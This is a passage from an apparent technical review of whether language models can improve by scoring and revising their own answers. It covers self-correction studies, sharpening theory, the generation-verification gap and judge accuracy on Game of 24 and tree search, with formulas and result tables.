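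They also argue that a method that uses several responses should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number. In multi-agent debate, for example, copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Debate used nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, slightly above a majority vote of three responses (82.5%) but below a majority vote of nine (88.2%).

The first prompt needs equal care. In a writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, a model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say to use them all. Self-correction then raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the concepts without any self-correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

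Both points apply to the ICRL experiment on Game of 24. ICRL and Best-of-N both used the short format for all 50 attempts, although a single long answer solved 47% of the puzzles. Song and colleagues did not include the more demanding baseline of generating 50 long answers and using SymPy to select a correct one.

### Scores, criticism and what counts as solved

In the GPT-4 loop, GPT-4's verdict determined when to stop, and its written criticism went into the next prompt. ICRL prompting, by contrast, runs for all 50 rounds whatever the scores are, so a false acceptance can't end it early, and its generator never receives false suggestions like (11 − 2) × 5 + 8. Stechly and colleagues did not test a loop with self-scores alone.

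The condition in their experiments closest to a bare score is the outside check that reports only "wrong". On Game of 24 it did almost as well as more detailed feedback (36% compared with 38%). This fits the view of Song and colleagues that a bare score can be enough, although SymPy's verdicts are far more reliable than a self-score.

The two teams also count success differently. The 3% is the success rate for the answer the loop returns or holds when time runs out, so it can be lower than the success rate of the first guess. ICRL's 90% is the share of puzzles for which at least one attempt so far was correct, so a user would need SymPy to find the right attempt. A sceptic would see this as another case of many guesses combined with a sound outside check.

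But that explanation covers only part of the result, because Best-of-N solved just 49% with the same number of guesses and the same check. Something in ICRL's prompts must have improved the guesses.

### What holds for newer models

Most of these negative results come from models released in 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that self-correction can work, but they also confirm that revision can make correct answers wrong, and that an extra round of checking adds little when a model already checks its work while solving.

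*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest gains from having models revisit their answers without outside feedback. It tested five newer models on tasks including SAT, which involves setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on SAT rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

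Stav and colleagues did not compare these gains with repeated sampling or majority voting, so some of the benefit could come from the second attempt itself. But Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about three quarters of its wrong SAT answers and kept all of its right ones, which would be unlikely if it had guessed again without checking.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on tasks that are harder to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across varied reasoning tasks, models gained more where two other language models had rated the answers easier to verify (correlation 0.65). This is evidence against the strong sceptical claim that ease of checking should matter little to a language model.

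Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for when revision pays. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $\rho$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it ruins. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\rho - a h.$$

Revision helps only if $\rho/h$, the ratio of the repair rate to the harm rate, is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's starting accuracy. For a model that starts at 95%, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the harm rate. A model that starts at 5% has few right answers to spoil, so the original GPT-4 loop on Game of 24 failed mainly because it didn't turn wrong answers into right ones.

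Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested one round of Self-Refine on Game of 24. The rates below follow from the changes they report:

| Model | Before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers ruined | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 33% | 65% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 18% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 33% | 45% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 85% | 13% | 87% |

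DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected the same share of its wrong answers as GPT-4o and changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost 33 points while GPT-4o gained 16, because it started with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Some of these losses may come from badly formatted answers rather than poor judgement. In the same experiment, another self-correction method, based on a checklist, lowered o3-mini's score on Game of 24 from 87% to 0%. A strong model is unlikely to have changed every correct solution into a wrong one through bad reasoning alone.

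The prompt also makes a large difference. Wan and colleagues had the model restate the problem's variables and constraints before trying again, instead of criticizing its answer. GPT-4o-mini then rose from 39% to 88%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 86%. On o3-mini and a small open model, their method matched or beat a majority vote across the tasks they tested. They used as many votes as revision rounds, but each round takes two model responses, so the comparison does not fully equalize compute.

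A wider survey of models gives mixed results. Zhang tested 29 models with publicly available weights on three sets of questions. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. The biggest gains could also include many new errors. One small Llama model rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong.

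Reasoning models gain less from judging their own answers partly because they already do much of the checking in their first response. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept sampling until a judge accepted an answer. Models gained least when they judged their own answers, and the gain was smallest for recent reasoning models. Lu and colleagues then searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. *RefineBench* (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 checks its work often in its first response and much less in later ones.

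Even within a single response, reconsidering an answer rarely changes it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined everything that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to maths problems. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and together they added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

Kang and colleagues' measure leaves out any checking before the first complete answer. On Game of 24, a model might try 10 + 4, see that the remaining 9, 13 and 14 cannot make 24, and choose another opening. Their measure would count that as ordinary problem-solving, although the ICRL judge makes the same kind of judgement. The result therefore shows that reconsidering a finished answer adds little, but it does not establish this for self-checking as a whole.

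Fewer studies have tested open-ended tasks. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write new questions for a reasoning test without copying existing ones. This task is closer to creative writing than Game of 24 is, although the researchers could still check the questions against fixed rules. Reflection raised the share of acceptable questions, but failed retries repeated the original type of mistake 85% of the time. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did.

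Outside help still has an advantage in the newer studies. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more when a model from a different family judged their answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains with and without outside resources, but steadier gains with them.

Outside checks can also help a model in advance, during training. According to the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, large-scale training can enable self-correction. Many reasoning models learned from rewards for answers that a program could verify. Such a model can check its own work on a new puzzle without an outside verifier, but its skill at checking may depend on the verifiers used in its training.

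## The middle view: self-scoring favours answers the model can already produce

A model receives no outside information while it scores its own answers, whatever it learned from verifiers in training. On the middle view, self-scoring can still improve results by shifting probability among answers the model could already give. This helps if the answers it rates highly tend to be good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) called this shift "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and developed a mathematical theory of it.

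### How results can improve without new information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out self-improvement. Let $X$ be some unknown fact about the world, $D$ the data that a model learned from, and $Z$ anything computed from $D$ alone. Then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; D),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to models that train on their own text. Random sampling adds variety, but it adds no information about $X$ unless something correlated with $X$ also enters the process. If a model never learned a person's date of birth, a thousand guesses and a thousand self-scores will not reveal it.

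Game of 24 is different because the four numbers and the rules already determine every solution. The model needs only computation to find one, so the inequality doesn't limit how many puzzles it can solve. Huang, Block and colleagues similarly describe self-improvement as a way to extract "hidden knowledge" that the model has but cannot easily reach.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further and argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. Its examples include mathematicians deriving theorems from axioms and AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a weak parallel for self-scoring because the rules of the game decided who had won. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) says instead that computation makes existing information easier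 to use but can't add to what the inputs contain. Under either description, a model could improve at Game of 24 by thinking longer.

Creative writing falls between the puzzle and the date of birth. A second reading can reveal a contradiction in the text, but readers decide whether a story is good, and the model's only information about their taste comes from its training.

### When reweighting helps

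A short derivation gives the exact condition for improvement. Suppose that a model gives answer $y$ to a problem with probability $\pi(y)$, and that a method multiplies this probability by a weight $w(y) \ge 0$ that depends on the self-score. Dividing by the average weight makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,w(y)}{E[w]}.$$

Here $E$ is the average over the model's original outputs. The average true quality after reweighting is $E[w r^*]/E[w]$, so the change is

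$$\frac{E[w r^*]}{E[w]} - E[r^*] = \frac{E[w r^*] - E[w]\,E[r^*]}{E[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, r^*)}{E[w]}.$$

Self-scoring helps exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the outputs the model produces, better ones tend to get larger weights. The identity also holds when quality is scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong, so it covers stories as well as puzzles.

A filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. For the judge described earlier, which accepts 8 of 10 right answers and 9 of 90 wrong ones, $E[w]$ is 0.17 and $E[w r^*]$ is 0.08. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.063. Dividing it by 0.17 gives a 37-point gain in the share of right answers, from 10% to 47%.

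The correlation has to hold among answers to the same problem. A judge that gives high scores to every answer on easy puzzles and low scores to every answer on hard ones may look accurate across a test set, but it can't help choose between answers to the same puzzle. Weights also can't help when all the answers to a puzzle are wrong. GPT-4 was close to this position on about half of the *Tree of Thoughts* puzzles, where 100 step-by-step attempts all failed. The tree search had more useful candidates to choose between because it scored single steps, and a model that never finishes a puzzle correctly may still write some first steps that can lead to 24.

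Best-of-N also fits the identity. If no two scores are equal, keeping the best of $N$ answers weights each answer by $N F(r)^{N-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the share of outputs that score $r$ or less. As $N$ grows, almost all the weight moves to the highest scores, so rare scoring errors at the top can outweigh accurate scoring everywhere else. Suppose 20% of answers are right and score 8, 1% are wrong but score 10, and the rest are wrong and score 3. The chance of keeping a right answer is 20% with one draw, 81% with ten and only 37% with 100.

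### A worked example of sharpening

In the simplest kind of sharpening, the weight is the model's own probability for an answer. One round of weighting squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Further rounds raise the original probabilities to higher powers. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and three wrong answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. After one round, the right answer has probability 0.09/0.255, or about 35%. With more rounds, its probability approaches 100%.

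Now suppose that the right answer starts at 0.2, behind wrong answers at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.25. The same procedure removes it.

| Power applied to the starting probabilities | Right answer starts at 0.3 | Right answer starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 16% |
| 10 | 75% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 99% | below 0.001% |

A model that is wrong 70% of the time can thus become right every time, because its wrong answers are split and none is as common as the right one. The procedure adds no information about the problem, and it works as long as the right answer starts out as the most likely one.

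Sharpening can raise average accuracy over a set of problems while lowering best-so-far success. For example, a model might start with a 0.3 probability of giving the right answer on each of 60 problems and a 0.2 probability on each of 40 others. Sharpening then raises its average accuracy from 26% to 60%, because it always answers the 60 correctly and never the 40. But its best-so-far success over 50 attempts falls from almost 100% to 60%, because more attempts no longer help on the 40.

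### Likelihood as the score, and the coverage condition

The theory of Huang, Block and colleagues uses the log-probability of a whole response as the self-reward:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

A model counts as sharpened if, on almost every prompt, it almost always gives the response that was most likely under the original model. An ordinary model often fails to do this, even if it picks the most likely next token at each step. Suppose it starts a response with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. Two equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each response that starts with A then has a probability of 30%, while the one that starts with B has a probability of 40%, so a model that picks A first misses the most likely response.

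Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. This is one precise sense in which judging a response can be easier than producing one. If a single response has more than half of the probability, however, picking the most likely token at each step will always find it.

How hard sharpening is depends on how often the model already gives its most likely response, $y^*(x)$. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

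$$C_{\text{cov}} = E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $1/p$ is the average number of draws it takes for a response with probability $p$ to appear. That is about 3.3 draws for a response with probability 0.3 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001.

Their main theorems, in plain words, are these:

- **A limit on sampling.** For some classes of models, any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient.
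- **Training on selected answers.** A method that draws many responses per prompt, keeps the likeliest and trains on it comes close to this limit. The theorem assumes that the trained model can represent the distribution of the selected responses.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A version that treats the log-probability as a reward also works, but it needs a clear margin between the most likely response and the runner-up. With deliberate exploration, it can avoid the dependence on coverage if the class of models has enough structure.

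None of these theorems is about correctness. Huang, Block and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful one. If the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.3, a method that meets the guarantee will reliably return the wrong one.

They tested the assumption by drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most likely one. This beat a single random draw for every combination of model and task, including Game of 24 with a small Llama-2 model already trained on the game. But accuracy sometimes fell as the number of draws grew. Some weak models' probabilities predicted correctness poorly, and on GSM8K a version of GPT-3.5 increasingly returned short responses, which have higher probability but leave out useful working.

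Training on the selected responses kept some of the benefit when the model gave only one answer. On a set of harder maths problems, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, rose by 19% relative to its original level when it chose the most likely token at each step. On GSM8K, the gain was only 1.8%. These figures are somewhat favourable because they come from the best point in each training run.

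In this framework, the self-reward can also be a grade that the model gives under a separate judging prompt, but Huang, Block and colleagues did not test one, and their guarantees for specific methods cover only log-probabilities. In Game of 24, a judge that works through the arithmetic can prefer an answer that the generator rarely gives. In the case where the right answer starts with probability 0.2, a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises the right answer's share among accepted answers to 0.16/0.24, or 67%, while sharpening by likelihood removes it.

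For creative writing, the most likely passage is not a practical target. If a passage has 200 tokens and each has at most a 90% chance of coming next, the whole passage has a probability of at most one in 1.4 billion. Huang, Block and colleagues offer a looser definition that accepts responses with nearly the highest log-probability, which makes the coverage requirement easier to meet. Whether more predictable stories are better is a separate question.

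### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much self-scoring improves the output of real models. They are a different team from the one behind ICRL prompting. If $J(f)$ is the average true quality of model $f$'s outputs and $f[w]$ is the same model after reweighting by its own scores, their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

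By the identity above, this is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, r^*)/E[w]$ averaged over prompts. Song, Zhang and colleagues likewise state that the gap is positive if weights and quality correlate positively on every prompt.

Training turns the gap into an improvement in the model only if the model's answers vary in quality, its scores are informative, and the trained model closely imitates the reweighted outputs. If imitation lowers quality by at most $\varepsilon$, a round of training improves the model by at least $\text{gap}(f) - \varepsilon$.

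The researchers drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model score each of its own answers once, and filtered the answers by score. On GSM8K, filtering failed to raise the smallest models' accuracy with nearly every way of scoring, even though these models got some questions right. With step-by-step scoring, filtering closed more of the distance to perfect accuracy for larger models. Filtering gave almost no gain on factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same fact as giving it. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of these questions correctly, and filtering by its own scores changed this by less than one percentage point.

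The Sudoku results are more relevant to Game of 24. Each puzzle had a four-by-four grid and a single solution, so a program could check an answer almost instantly.

| Qwen-2 model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Only the largest model benefited, and its accuracy nearly tripled, to about 26%. A task that is easy to check in principle doesn't guarantee a gap, because the model still needs enough skill to check it. Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller models check maths better because they saw more of it in training.

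The same model can also judge answers differently when given different scoring prompts. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three prompts used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. Asking the same model again can therefore help if the new prompt leads to different mistakes.

With repeated training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The chance of getting at least one right answer rose when a model had few attempts but fell when it had many, as in the worked example with 100 problems. Some models improved by more than their gap in the first round, but the researchers traced the excess to better answer formatting.

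### What newer theory adds

Later theory follows the process over many rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat the gap as a force that drives training and weakens as it closes. Let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answers it selects. Both fall at rates that depend on the difference between them:

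$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E(t), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E(t), \qquad \alpha > \beta,$$

where $E(t)$ grows with $U_s - U_v$. If this relation is roughly linear, both quantities approach a limit exponentially, which matches the quick early gains and later plateau in their experiments. For a given starting uncertainty about selected answers, a larger initial gap leads to a lower final uncertainty about ordinary answers.

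These equations describe a pattern, and Sun and colleagues did not derive them from how a neural network learns. The equations also measure ability by low uncertainty, so a model that becomes sure of a wrong answer would count as improving.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic result for repeated rounds with log-probability as the reward. One round can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability thinly. Over $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the part of the error bound that depends explicitly on the starting model shrinks exponentially with $T$, and the rest falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

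But "error" here means that the final model gives too little probability to its own favourite answer, right or wrong. The claim to overcome a poor start also depends on an assumption. The bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. Since $c$ includes the starting round, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the one that stays. A very unsure starting model has a small $c$, which still weakens the guarantee after any number of rounds.

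He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, connect the theory to the worked example most directly. They study training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model converges on that answer, even if it is wrong. They extend the analysis to several rewards based on the model's confidence.

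In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using its confidence as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that removing wrong majority answers from the training signal prevented a later collapse, but this requires outside knowledge of which answers are wrong.

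He and colleagues also found that sharpening on one problem can affect another. They trained the model on six problems where its highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Those two were favourable choices, because the model had also learned to answer them correctly when trained on them directly. Still, the result shows that sharpening can't be fully explained one problem at a time, because all problems share the same weights.

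### A loop that reads its own failures

Sharpening describes Best-of-N well, since the program chooses among answers from a fixed distribution. ICRL prompting changes the distribution because the generator's prompt gets longer after each round, so an answer that was very unlikely at the start can become likely.

For example, all three finished answers in the sample buffer for 4, 9, 10 and 13 are wrong, so no weighting of them can yield 24. But a generator that uses the step scores to repair the first attempt writes a new, correct solution.

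The covariance identity still holds formally. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the buffer of earlier attempts and scores, and $w(y) = \pi(y \mid \mathcal{B})/\pi(y)$ for every answer $y$ that had nonzero probability at the start, then the average weight is 1 and the gain is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, r^*)$. But $w(y)$ is no longer a simple function of the self-score for $y$, which may not exist yet. It depends on everything the generator infers from earlier attempts, so the identity doesn't explain the gain.

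Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, offer a possible mechanism. In their setup, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) reads a question, several responses and a reward for each response. They prove that some setting of its weights makes it adjust its output as if it were training on a ranking of those responses. The output can then differ from every response in the prompt. Wrong rewards act like wrong training labels, so the quality of the scores limits the quality of the correction.

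The proof concerns a simplified problem in which each response is a list of numbers and its quality is measured by its distance from a target. Unlike two arithmetic expressions, two such lists have points between them. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them in a model like GPT-4.1.

Song and colleagues, who developed ICRL prompting, argue that their loop does more than search. When they gave the model no rewards and only asked it for different answers, its best-so-far result was lower. They conclude that ICRL can "genuinely generate novel responses" that are better than those found by exploration.

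In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and wrote abstracts for them. The reward was based on how much of the real abstract's wording the model's version contained. ICRL reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. This shows that a model can use scores to find text that it was very unlikely to write unaided. But the program computed each score from the real abstract, which gave the model outside information in every round, so the experiment doesn't show what a self-score could add.

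On Game of 24, a response can be new to the buffer even if the model could already produce it. GPT-4.1 solved far more puzzles in a single long answer than in the short format that ICRL used, so it could evidently find many solutions under another prompt that it rarely found under the short one. A defender of the middle view could say that the buffer also acts as a prompt that brings out what the model can already do.

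Without a limit, that reply would explain any result, because everything a model writes with fixed weights is something it "could already produce" under some prompt. The claim is testable only if the prompt and the number of draws are fixed. One test would be to draw thousands of independent answers from the original prompt for each puzzle that ICRL solved and Best-of-N did not. If correct answers turned up at a low but steady rate, ICRL would look like an efficient way to find them. If none turned up, reweighting the original answers could not explain ICRL's success.

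Fifty attempts are too few to decide this. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 attempts, so the model may still be able to solve a puzzle that Best-of-N failed to solve.

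## How accurately models judge Game of 24

Self-scores help only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong answers to the same problem. Researchers can test this directly on Game of 24 because SymPy can check every verdict on a finished expression. A model's judgments of unfinished attempts are harder to evaluate, and most of the evidence about them comes from experiments that replace the generator or the judge.

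### GPT-4 as a checker of finished expressions

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 4,100 finished expressions, and it was right 87.0% of the time. It accepted 320 of the 3,071 wrong expressions, a false acceptance rate of 10.4%, and rejected 213 of the 1,029 right ones, a false rejection rate of 20.7%. That accuracy is less impressive given that rejecting every expression would have been right 75% of the time.

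The prompt asked for the expression's value and then a verdict, with no working in between. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on where the expression came from:

| Expressions | Number | Correct value | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 1,000 | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| Solutions with one operation changed | 1,000 | 47.5% | 92.1% |
| Solutions with one number changed | 1,000 | 52.2% | 82.9% |
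| Random expressions | 1,000 | 48.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4's own answers | 100 | 55% | 71% |

GPT-4 miscalculated about half of the random expressions but still rejected nearly all of them, because a wrong value is rarely 24. Arithmetic mistakes matter more for correct solutions, where almost any mistake leads to a rejection. GPT-4 also rejected some expressions after correctly computing that they equal 24. Its arithmetic accuracy on random expressions rose from 48.8% to 60.3% when the prompt asked only for the value and didn't mention 24.

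GPT-4 did worst when judging its own answers, which are the ones that matter for self-scoring. Of the 320 false acceptances, 295 were changed or random expressions, and of the 213 false rejections, 209 were correct solutions. The remaining 25 false acceptances and 4 false rejections were among GPT-4's own answers, of which 71 were wrong and 29 right. GPT-4 therefore accepted about 35% of its own wrong answers, assuming that none of the changed or random expressions happened to be correct.

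The higher rate could have causes other than GPT-4 judging its own answers more leniently. Its own answers came only from the harder puzzles, while the other expressions came from all 1,000. The short judging prompt also did not list the four given numbers, so GPT-4 could not detect when an answer that equals 24 left one of them out.

### What the error rates imply

Given GPT-4's overall error rates, only about 29% of the answers it accepts are right when 5% of guesses are right, compared with about 88% when half of the guesses are right.

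The same rates predict how a loop should perform if GPT-4 keeps guessing until it accepts an answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a guess is right. The chance that a given round ends the loop is

$$a = p(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FAR}.$$

If every guess and every verdict is independent, the chance of accepting a right answer within $n$ rounds is

$$S_n = \frac{p(1-\text{FRR})}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^n\right].$$

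With $p$ = 5%, $a$ is about 14% and $S_{15}$ is about 26%. More rounds would barely help, because the first fraction caps success at 29%. But Stechly and colleagues' self-critique loop solved only 3% of the puzzles, so the independence assumption must be badly wrong.

One problem for the self-checking loop is that some puzzles are much harder for GPT-4 than others. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance per guess on every puzzle, 15 guesses checked by SymPy would solve 54% of them, but they solved only 28%. If instead it had a one-in-six chance per guess on 30 of the 100 puzzles and no chance on the other 70, the SymPy-checked guesses would solve 28, matching the actual result, and the self-checking loop would solve about 18. The real split is less extreme, since 25 guesses solved 42% of the puzzles and this one allows at most 30%. But it shows how uneven difficulty hurts the loop, because each extra round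 on a puzzle GPT-4 can't solve only adds another chance to accept a wrong answer.

The judge may also miss the mistakes that the generator tends to make. If its false acceptance rate is 35% instead of 10.4%, the predicted success rate falls from 26% to about 11%, assuming every puzzle is equally hard. Accounting for differences in difficulty as well lowers it to about 9%.

The rest of the shortfall may come from the feedback. The formula assumes GPT-4 starts fresh on each guess, but the loop added its earlier answers and its often mistaken criticisms of them to the prompt, which could have made later guesses worse. The experiment does not isolate this effect, and with only 100 puzzles, chance could also explain part of the difference between 9% and 3%.

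A judge that can reason before answering avoids most of these problems. When GPT-4 worked step by step from a prompt that listed the given numbers, it judged 98.8% of the 4,100 expressions correctly. It accepted only 6 of the 3,071 wrong ones and rejected 44 of the 1,029 right ones. With these error rates, the formula predicts 51% success if all puzzles are equally hard and about 28% with the crude split. The loop actually solved 32%, so uneven difficulty is enough to explain most of the remaining failures. Checking finished expressions was therefore no longer GPT-4's main obstacle.

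### Changing the generator or the judge

Tree search and ICRL prompting depend on the harder judgement of whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* provides indirect evidence on this by giving the two roles to different models:

| Generator | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 74% |

Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as the judge raises the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, while using it as the generator raises the rate by 43 to 45. The two models were almost equally bad at answering directly, with success rates of 6% for GPT-3.5 and 7.3% for GPT-4. The large difference appeared only when they had to propose single steps for a search. *Tree of Thoughts* concludes that generating good steps is the bottleneck.

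Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, repeated the comparison with open models of very different sizes. The generators were Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the smallest judge was a Gemma model with 2 billion. The figures are averages over attempts:

| Generator | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Tree search, 2B judge | Tree search, 8B judge | Tree search, 70B judge |
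|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

The 8B generator did better with a direct answer than with tree search, whichever judge it used. For the 70B generator, tree search with the 2B judge brought almost no gain over a step-by-step answer, while the 8B judge tripled the success rate. Going from the 8B to the 70B judge brought only a marginal further gain, though Chen, Wang and colleagues say this of larger judges in general.

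Despite the plateau, a much better judge than the 8B model would have helped. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the judge with a program that knew which steps could lead to 24 and chose correctly at a set rate. Success kept rising as this rate increased. But the 70B model was apparently not much better at judging than the 8B one. When a program supplied candidate steps of a fixed quality, the 8B, 27B and 70B judges also performed almost identically.

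Part of the generator's weakness was in combining its three arithmetic steps into one final expression. The smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead, so they could fail even when every earlier step was right. A judge that scores the remaining numbers can't correct that mistake.

### Does tree search need a judge with 90% accuracy?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the judge is decisive. They tested GSM8K and text-to-SQL (translating a question into a database query), and used one generator, CodeLlama with 13 billion weights, for all answers.

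To control the judge's accuracy, the experiment used a program with access to the right answer. It returned the true score with a set probability and the opposite score otherwise. At 80% accuracy or less, tree search did worse than scoring several finished answers and keeping the best. It overtook this simpler method only at about 90%, and it was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

Most real judges in the study fell short of that level. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right one the higher score 76% to 77% of the time on the two text-to-SQL sets and 94% of the time on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 did so 64% to 72% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 87% on Game of 24. The judges also had to answer with a single token, and the best Game of 24 result shows how much a judge can gain from reasoning before it answers.

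The 90% threshold does not directly apply to Game of 24. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that it is based on a single generator. Also, the alternative to tree search is to choose among finished answers, and on Game of 24 often none of them is right, so search can be worthwhile even with a less accurate judge.

How accurate the judge must be also depends on how many candidates the search keeps. Suppose only one of ten possible steps can lead to 24, and the judge labels each step correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The search prefers steps labelled good and breaks ties at random. If it keeps one step, it keeps the step that can lead to 24 only 36% of the time. If it keeps five, it keeps that step 87% of the time. With a judge that is 90% accurate, a search that keeps one step still keeps the right one only 59% of the time.

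This fits the results in *Tree of Thoughts*, where keeping five candidates instead of one raised success from 45% to 74%. Chen, White and colleagues instead used a search that always continues from the highest-scoring partial answer. They found that it would commit to a wrong partial program with a high score and hardly explore anything else. A rough judge can be good enough for a search that keeps several candidates, but it is much less useful when one mistake decides the outcome.

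### Reasoning models and Countdown

Reasoning models can do much of this search and checking within a single answer, but Game of 24 still gave them trouble in mid-2025. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave three of them 25 easier puzzles and then 25 harder ones. Each set came in one prompt, the models could not use code, and the results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles | Overall |
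|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

The test is small, and three of the harder puzzles appear twice. Asking for 25 solutions at once may also have lowered the scores. Wan and colleagues measured 85% for DeepSeek-R1 with a different set-up. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures don't show what the best models can do now.

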